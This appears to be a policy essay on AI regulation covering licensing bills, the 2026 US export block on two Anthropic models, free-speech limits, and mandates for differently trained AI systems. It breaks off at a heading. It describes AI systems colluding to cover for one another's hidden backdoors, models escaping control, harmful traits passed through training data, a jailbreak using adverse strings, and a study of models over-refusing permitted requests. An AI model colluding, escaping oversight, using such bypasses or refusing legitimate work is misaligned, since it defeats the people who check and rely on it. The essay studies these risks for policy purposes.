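CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency instead of control. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the reporting duty mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened, so a regulator who relied on those reports would not learn about most of the near misses that a safety record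 needs. After AI agents attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend wider reporting.

California's two newer laws cover those who assess and audit AI. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, sets up a system of independent assessments that the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzes an earlier version of the bill that would have had the state consider an auditor's past misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and poor documentation before suspending its registration. A legislature could write a similar track-record rule for developers.

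The FRONTIER Act most resembles a licensing law, because a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement would list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about safety. The bill gives the government no grounds to reject a complete statement, and a developer operating without one would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

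Assessors would need a license under the same bill. The government would have to revoke it if models the assessor had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended repair. Developers could face fines and court orders, but they would not need a license. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

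The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from adding their own rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this ban targets. The ban also covers requirements that a developer obtain accreditation or other approval before training or releasing a model, so it would probably block a state developer license. States would keep control over their own purchasing and could still refuse to buy from developers with poor safety records.

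Anthropic's two positions on halting models are hard to reconcile. In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for compulsory testing and a power to block or reverse the release of models that fell short. An aircraft maker has to show that its design meets the standard before anyone flies in it. To halt a model under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the government would have to show a judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

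Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents that developers have recently disclosed caused losses on that scale. The test concerns future risk, so a model could meet it without having caused any damage, but the government would have little history to cite when persuading a judge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two bills use almost the same figures for deaths and damage and differ mainly in who can order a halt.

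California's recommendations would go further by requiring developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI. A shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger.

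State officials might assign auditors to developers, which would end a conflict of interest that auditors acknowledge. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies that hire them, CalMatters reports. None of this is law yet. The earliest legislators could introduce bills is December 7. They would have to decide whether an auditor's objection should block a release. If it did, mandatory testing would amount to licensing releases.

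In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single statutory regulator. The regulator could license developers or halt models only if Parliament gave it those powers.

### The export block of summer 2026

The US government has already halted two frontier models without a licensing law. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier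 model on national security grounds.

Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only a spoken description of the method, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

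According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the controls on June 30 and access returned the next day. RANE (2026) reports that Fable 5 would now fall back on an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

Anthropic says it spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others before release. It still received a sudden order without detailed written reasons. A license based on its safety record would have given the company's conduct some formal weight, and a hearing would have made officials defend their evidence.

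Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington. РБК-Украина's *Смерть 50 человек или миллиард убытков*, a Russian-language summary of Politico's reporting, states that this restriction appeared after the export block. A connection is plausible, since the clause would rule out almost exactly what the government had done. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill reflected the policy framework the company had published in June.

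Others shared Anthropic's wish to confine the power to a single procedure. The FRONTIER Act, whose text dates from nearly six weeks after the export order, would make the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this clause might not have prevented the June order, because the government could have claimed to be acting on other national security grounds.

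### The free-speech objection

US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require government permission to speak or publish. Critics of licensing argue that a model's code and output are both speech, so a license to release a model resembles a license to print. A federal appeals panel gave them some support in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), when it treated encryption source code as expression and struck down export rules that required a license to publish it. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they could decide it.

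A license that depends on past conduct is more vulnerable to a legal challenge than one that depends only on a model's test results. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down a newspaper because of what it had already printed. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC had revoked the registration of an investment adviser's company after his criminal convictions, then tried to stop him from publishing newsletters. The Court ruled for him based on the wording of the statute, and three justices would have reached the same result under the First Amendment.

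Supporters of licensing reply that a frontier model is mainly a working product. A regulator can judge how a company protects its model weights, tests whether the model helps people make weapons, and reports incidents, without considering the opinions the model expresses. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output that way at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

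Even if courts decide that releasing a model is speech, a licensing requirement with careful procedures might be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed officials to hold back a film only for a short, fixed period while they went to court. The officials had to prove that the film was not protected speech, and the court had to rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a license because they dislike the applicant. A track-record scheme could meet that requirement by listing the conduct that leads to suspension and excluding a model's viewpoint from consideration.

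Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* procedure, since the government would have to convince a judge before it stopped a model. California's proposed orders would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to suspend them. The FRONTIER Act would be the easiest to challenge under *Freedman*, because the Secretary could halt a model for up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer would have to sue, and the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

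Waiting for a judge could be dangerous if a model were already copying itself to outside computers. Congress could let the government act without a judge's approval for a few days, but require it to seek that approval within that time. Suspending a developer for a poor safety record is seldom so urgent, so a regulator could usually wait for the judge.

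## The case for requiring differently trained AI systems, and the evidence on shared errors

If a regulator shuts down a model, every hospital and bank that relies on it loses it on the same day. A flaw in the model could have the same effect. Some researchers therefore want critical sectors to use AI systems trained in different ways.

The first argument for requiring differently trained AI systems is that one flaw should not disable every bank, hospital or ministry at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. A faulty AI model can be harder to notice than those crashes, because it can keep running while giving the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that such a failure can look like success, because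 several systems give the same confident answer and none flags a problem.

Attackers also benefit when systems are alike. *Generative AI Governance*, by Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, cites a 2023 study in which Zou and colleagues added strings of text to requests and got chatbots from several companies to produce content their safeguards should have blocked. An attacker who finds a string like that can use it against many institutions.

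The second argument is that AI systems with different training should find it harder to act together against people. It assumes much more capable systems than the first argument does, and there is much less evidence for it.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Failures are correlated when several systems fail on the same case more often than independent errors would produce. Suppose a hospital checks each prescription with two AI systems, and each fails with probability p. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability p². Now suppose that a share b of each system's failures has a cause common to both, such as the same error in their training data. Both then fail with probability of about

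bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, which always affect both systems. The second covers the remaining failures, which coincide only by chance.

If each system fails once in a hundred cases (p = 0.01) and the failures have no common causes, both fail in 0.0001 of cases, or once in 10,000. If a tenth of failures have a common cause (b = 0.1), the probability that both fail rises to about 0.0011, eleven times as high. A third system that shares the same common cause would barely help, because all three would still fail together in 0.001 of cases. Halving either b or p would prevent about half of the joint failures, so a hospital could gain about as much from two better systems as from two less similar ones.

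### Whether different systems would find it harder to collude

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could use extremely capable AI systems, even on safety problems, without trusting any one of them. A system asked to check another's work might cover for it, but Drexler argued that people can readily prevent such collusion among systems that only answer questions. He added that collusion becomes harder as the number of participants grows and as their knowledge, abilities and roles diverge. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates the problem as finding conditions under which collusion would be a losing strategy even for a completely selfish system.

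Suppose a ministry has one AI system design a control program for the power grid and asks five others to look for hidden dangers. If the program contains a backdoor, one honest report is enough to expose it. The ministry can prevent the systems from exchanging messages and erase their memory between tasks, so that they can't agree to stay silent. It can also plant flaws to see which systems report them. All of this works less well if the five are copies of one model, because each copy can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do itself.

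Critics reply that systems much more intelligent than people might all see that they would gain by cooperating with one another. They might also predict each other's behavior well enough to cooperate without communicating, while people could not predict what the systems would do. Drexler responds that such a broad claim about intelligence is no reason to dismiss a promising method, and that critics should spell out their assumptions. Some people who find his argument convincing for large and varied groups still expect two very capable systems to collude if people only set them against each other. A rule that required only two different systems would therefore do little to prevent collusion.

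An experiment on related models gives the argument some indirect support. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a language model favor owls, then had it write only sequences of numbers. After they trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The preference generally did not transfer when the second model had a different base model, the underlying model that developers adapt for particular uses. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, and filtering the numbers did not stop them. The experiment concerned training and did not test whether systems would collude once deployed, but it suggests that two systems with the same base model are a poor choice when one has to check the other.

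### Three possible mandates

A legislature could require diversity in at least three ways. It could make each operator use two dissimilar systems for an important task, make developers vary their data or objectives, or limit how much of a sector may depend on one model.

| Mandate | Who must comply | What it protects against best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unlike systems for one task | Hospitals, banks and agencies | A wrong output that takes effect unnoticed | Somebody has to settle every disagreement |
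| Different data or objectives | Developers | Blind spots and hidden traits that models acquire in training | Nobody knows how much difference is enough |
| A cap on one model's share of a sector | Operators, under a regulator that tracks use | A whole sector failing at once | Some operators may have to use a less accurate model |

*AI in Government* (prue, 2025) proposes that government agencies buy a range of models, with the strictest diversity requirements for national security, courts and essential infrastructure. As a precedent, prue cites a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make critical electronic components. That policy protected the supply of components, but if both factories built the same design, they also reproduced its flaws.

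Having a backup supplier is still worthwhile. When the US export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer, any institution that depended on them needed another supplier, whether or not the models were faulty. A second company with a very similar model would have met that need.

No AI law in the United States or the European Union yet requires institutions to use differently trained systems. The EU's AI Act mentions redundancy, including backup plans, as one way to make high-risk systems robust, but it does not require a backup system to be trained differently. A separate EU law on digital resilience requires banks to assess their dependence on individual technology suppliers. In *Model Monoculture Risk*, a finance paper that has not been peer reviewed, Frimpong (2026) argues that existing rules examine each firm's models but overlook convergence across the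 sector. He suggests that the AI Act might increase convergence because banks under pressure to comply may all buy the same ready-made products, but he offers no data on whether this has happened.

### Reactors and aircraft

Nuclear regulators have required diverse safety equipment since the 1980s. In February 1983, a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically because both of its shutdown circuit breakers, which were of the same design, failed to open. An operator shut it down by hand about 25 seconds later. The following year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants like Salem to install equipment, diverse from the normal shutdown system, that would start emergency cooling water and stop the turbine if the shutdown failed. For digital controls, the commission asks companies to analyze what would happen if a shared software fault disabled a safety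 function. If the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant needs a different means of protection, which can be much simpler than the main system.

Aircraft makers use diversity in flight controls. On the Airbus A310, two different programs run the slats and flaps, the movable wing parts that add lift at low speed. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe how the system continuously compares the two outputs and disconnects itself if they differ by too much for too long. The crew can still land safely. The later A320 has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software. Boeing's 777 runs its main flight-control program on three kinds of processor.

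Swedish railways also used paired programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed. A stopped train is usually safe, so the railway did not need to know which program was right. Many AI decisions have no such safe default. If two systems disagree about whether a patient needs surgery, delay may be as dangerous as following either answer, so the hospital needs a doctor who can decide.

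### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers had hoped that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in a study published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

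Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and checked the results against a 28th program that had already been through millions of tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and in some cases eight of the 27 failed at once. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the conclusion that a model based on independent errors "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, they gave very similar answers.

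Supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The study used one problem, solved by students, so it cannot show how often professional teams would fail together. It also did not show that a second program is useless, because many failures affected only one program. It did show that using separate teams is not enough to justify squaring one program's failure rate to estimate how often two would fail together.

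Cost also kept the method mostly within safety-critical industries. As *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, writing N independent versions used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper. However, the versions may be less independent if the same model writes them all.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

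*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of language models. It measures how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

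Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. However, accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even when their companies and architectures differed. This would make a diversity mandate less effective, since hospitals and banks would want the most accurate models. Part of the pattern may come from the tests, because if an answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may choose those more often.

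More recent results also show shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. If k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. In Kohli's main test r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models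 with similarly correlated errors could never raise this above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in that test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Human annotators also made some of the same errors, but they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same measure.

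| Test | Majority vote, percent correct | Best single model, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Kohli's main test, 9 models | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Same task, different sentences | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7 | 91.2 |

These comparisons are slightly biased against the vote, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results, while a hospital would have to choose one in advance. But Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, and even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

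Two other papers suggest that the problem affects more than one kind of question. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models classifying software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, when every pair of models is equally correlated, adding models may not reduce the error rate below a fixed limit above zero. The term bp in the formula for two systems sets a similar limit.

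The evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions about past events to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. But he calculated each error by subtracting the actual outcome from the forecast, and the outcome was the same for all three models. Three forecasters who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. The 0.77 figure therefore reflects both shared flaws and ordinary uncertainty about the outcomes.

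Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch, but found none. His test used experienced forecasters and had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of monoculture than shared errors are. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, in which time was a river or a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. They found that about 80 percent of answers used the river metaphor and the rest used many rarer ones.

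Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to how the original paper measured similarity. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 percent still passed the paper's threshold for high similarity. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remained, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. Changing only the prompt made the models' answers more varied. This might help a novelist, but there is little reason to expect it to remove a factual error that several models learned in training.

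### Why companies might converge anyway

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed how a more accurate algorithm could leave everyone worse off. In a simple version of their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own human reviewers or an algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second hires from the same ranking, with the same mistakes, instead of getting a second opinion from its own reviewers. Each firm may still do better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but together they may make worse hires than if both had kept their reviewers. Krishnan and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

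Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is the best economic argument for a mandate, because neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm on its own. But it shows only that such harm is possible. Kim and colleagues looked for the harm in a simulation with real résumés and job descriptions, in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. Even with 20 employers using a variety of models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. However, some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs.

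The simulation gave mixed support to a mandate. Employers were least successful at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model, as the theory predicts. They did best with the latest model from each company, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection did, because the newer models' accuracy mattered more than the extra variety. Applicants who received job offers were happier under a monoculture, because several employers wanted the same people and those people could choose. Monoculture also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model.

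Models with the same base may share errors even when they are adapted with different data. Krishnan and colleagues used records of 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of eight US firms. They adapted a copy of Meta's Llama 2 for each firm, using only that firm's hiring data. The copies tended to wrongly reject the same people, while simpler statistical models of similar accuracy did not. These preliminary findings suggest that a rule requiring varied training data would have to cover the base model, and that variety need not reduce accuracy when a simple model is adequate for the task.

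### How much variety is best

Diversity could also slow model collapse, the gradual loss of quality when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models over ten rounds of training. They divided a fixed amount of text equally among the models in each group. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output, then divided it again for the next round of training. They measured how well each model predicted real text from Wikipedia.

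A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it had all the text, but then it deteriorated quickly. Over the full ten rounds, four models did best. The group of 16 started badly, because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. With a larger model, the best group size over ten rounds rose from four to 16, and it continued to rise in a run of 20 rounds.

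Regulators should not treat four or 16 as the right number of suppliers. The main models in the experiment had about 125 million parameters, and leading models are thousands of times larger. The total amount of text was also fixed, so each added model left less for the others, and the experiment could not fully separate the benefit of variety from the harm of having less data. Real developers do not divide a fixed supply of text equally, but scarce data would still harm their models if a mandate prevented them from using the same good data.

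### What a regulator could measure

Regulators could already measure ordinary shared errors by giving every model used in a sector the same confidential test and counting how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer. They could then use Kohli's formula to estimate how many independent opinions the sector has. Kim and colleagues point out that existing leaderboards already provide enough data for such comparisons. Testing can reveal similarities that aren't apparent from the suppliers' names. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

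A developer could also tell the regulator, in confidence, which base model it started from, where its training data came from and whether it trained on another model's output. The regulator would still need to know who uses the model, because it could not enforce a cap on market share without that information. Frimpong notes that banks often use AI inside services they buy from other companies, and that this AI may not appear in the bank's own list of models.

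A diversity score alone would be easy to game, because an inaccurate model can have independent errors. When Krishnan and colleagues used Llama 2 without adapting it, its errors were uncorrelated across firms because it could hardly predict hiring decisions. A regulator would need to set a minimum accuracy before giving credit for diversity.

Testing works much less well for rare disasters. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that when programs must be extremely reliable, experiments cannot establish that separately written ones fail independently. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single test machine would take more than 100,000 years to run that long. AI systems in hospitals fail much more often than that, so testing could show whether they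 make the same errors. But it could not rule out a rare flaw that would disable them all, or show that they would refuse to collude given a real opportunity.

### What diversity would cost in accuracy

The drawbacks of requiring differently trained systems depend heavily on which mandate a legislature chooses. Suppose the best model for reading scans fails in 1 percent of cases and the best alternative with different training fails in 3 percent. If a cap made half of all hospitals switch to the alternative, the average failure rate would double to 2 percent. In return, a flaw found in only one of the models would affect half the hospitals instead of all of them. Patients would face the higher failure rate every day in exchange for protection against an event that might never happen. If the best models had the same flaw, patients would get very little protection in return.

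A cap could therefore force hospitals to use a worse system, and the risk would be greatest in sectors where only a few companies offer an adequate model. A regulator could reduce this risk by applying the cap only when enough models meet a minimum standard of accuracy. It could also waive the cap where users can switch quickly to a backup.

Requiring two systems in every hospital would have a different effect, because the weaker one would act only as a check. Suppose that a tenth of the better system's failures also affect the weaker one, and that the two give the same wrong answer whenever both fail. In 10,000 scans, the better system would make 100 errors on its own. With the check, about 13 of those would go undetected, or about 51 if half of the better system's failures affected both. In the first case, the two would disagree on about 370 other scans, and the better system would be right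 in most of them. A doctor would have to review all of these, and the benefit would disappear if the doctor just followed one of the systems.

The second system can be something other than a language model. Gradient Institute recommends using rule-based checks and human review alongside AI systems, and nuclear plants have long relied on backups that are simpler than the equipment they protect. A hospital that uses an advanced model to write prescriptions could run a small conventional program that blocks any dose above a safe maximum. The program would contain very little medical knowledge and would never have to choose the treatment.

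## The case for democratic consent to each major use of AI

Licensing and training rules govern how companies build AI systems, but not where governments may use them. In early 2026, this question led to a contract dispute when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. In March, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, object that a company's resolve, rather than a law, had restrained the department.

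Advocates of democratic consent want the public to decide, through its institutions, whether to allow each major use of AI, and to be able to reverse those decisions. Legislators would have to write a fixed list of banned uses before they knew what the systems could do, though such a list would be simpler. A licensing agency can judge whether a model is safe, but that doesn't settle whether people want it to decide who gets a pension. A legislature could accept a model for translating letters to pensioners and reject the same model for choosing whom to investigate.

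Goodwin and Salem argue that purchasing contracts now settle many of these questions. When a US agency writes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and respond to public comments. When it buys a general-purpose AI system, the public has no say in the contract terms or the system's settings, even though these can matter as much as a regulation would.

### AI as a fourth power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) offers a theory of why this matters, treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies when others treat its outputs as decisions, must plan around it and cannot easily bypass it. The paper does not claim that such a system is conscious or should have legal rights.

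They argue that an AI system's only authority comes from the people who delegate their judgment to it. Voters can replace a government and customers can leave a company, but an AI system cannot explain itself or promise reform when it fails. They would therefore divide control over AI as the US Constitution divides power. Local communities could veto a deployment after an impact assessment, and authority to use AI would expire unless renewed. National bodies with subpoena power would investigate, and publicly owned AI would reduce dependence on companies.

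The framework is useful for spotting who has gained power, but calling AI an actor could help officials blame the software for their own choices. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave it to future work to settle who should answer for the harm, and they name their remedies without working out the procedures.

### Advice and consent

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, develops one of those procedures for the US federal government. The Senate confirms the heads of departments but not most of their staff, partly because any one employee can do only limited damage. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who led the department.

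Congress would first name "Protected Use Cases" and prohibit AI in them by default. O'Keefe suggests including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Congress would exempt narrow AI systems, along with testing and development, so that agencies could build systems specific enough to propose.

The president would then send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards and its test results. The proposal would also state who could operate the system, for what purposes, and which later changes would be allowed. After negotiations and amendments, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill authorizing that one deployment. Federal employees who willfully used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who willfully helped them.

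O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines mortgage applications, security camera footage and intelligence files, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might uncover thousands of real crimes. But a malicious government could use it to investigate only its opponents, and defendants rarely succeed in proving selective prosecution. Approval in advance matters most in cases like this, where a court can do little afterwards.

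### Approvals that expire

An approval is much easier to give than to withdraw. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress could not overturn an executive decision alone. To cancel an approved AI system, Congress would have to pass another law, and if the president vetoed it, overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

A sunset clause reverses that burden, because either chamber can end the approval by declining to renew it. O'Keefe mentions sunset clauses as an option for particularly risky deployments, but they should be the norm if consent is meant to be reversible.

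A sunset clause for AI would need to end the system's operation, not just the power to approve new uses. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which permits surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress deadlocked over renewing it. Yet *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies were expected to continue the surveillance under existing certifications until March 2027. The clause should also bar the executive from renewing the authorization, because executives can renew such powers indefinitely, as US presidents have done every year since 1979 with the national emergency over Iran.

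### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Even a carefully limited approval would fail if the president could order the system to exceed it. Human employees provide some protection because they can refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. An article in Lawfare warns of "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever controls them because they do not fear punishment.

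Law-following AI is the proposed substitute for that human refusal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* uses the term both for agents that refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones, and for the policy of requiring such agents in certain settings. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, which assumes that a person acting for someone else still has an independent duty to obey the law.

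Researchers have only begun to test whether models behave this way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) identifies just one earlier study, by Mavi and colleagues, that gave models unlawful targeting orders to see whether they would refuse. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) checks whether agents break EU law while handling ordinary requests, but it does not test tasks with several dependent steps, which would make up most of a government agent's work.

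A model can also be too obedient to rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, even when the request raised no separate safety concern. The researchers did not ask models to enforce such rules, but the results suggest that models are poor at telling a valid law from an official's unlawful command, which a law-following agent would need to do.

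Existing laws may not suit AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on a person's intent, and that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when software does them at enormous speed and scale. Forethought lists basic open questions, including which laws AI systems should follow and how they should decide that an action would probably break one. O'Keefe, who helped develop the idea of designing AI to follow the law, now argues that it is not enough on its own because clever systems will find loopholes, which are legal to exploit. This is one of his reasons for wanting Congress to examine each system.

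### Who can demand the records

An oversight body cannot enforce an approval if it never learns what the system did. Suppliers often cannot provide this information, because government contracts may forbid them to keep any data. Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI and preserve the logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious behavior to a court or congressional committee. In Britain, a transparency standard already sets out what departments must share about the algorithms they use, according to Tennison (2026) in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*.

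Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why voluntary disclosure is not enough. From 2015 the government claimed that welfare recipients owed it money based on automated income averaging, a method it later conceded was unlawful. A royal commission with power to compel evidence established that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would need new legislation, but officials went ahead without it. The software was far simpler than a modern AI model, but a rule requiring a vote would have made the legal problem public before anyone received a demand.

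In Congress, subpoenas usually depend on the majority party. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and government technology. A president whose own party controlled Congress would face less pressure, which is the argument for also giving subpoena power to an independent body.

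### A publicly owned alternative

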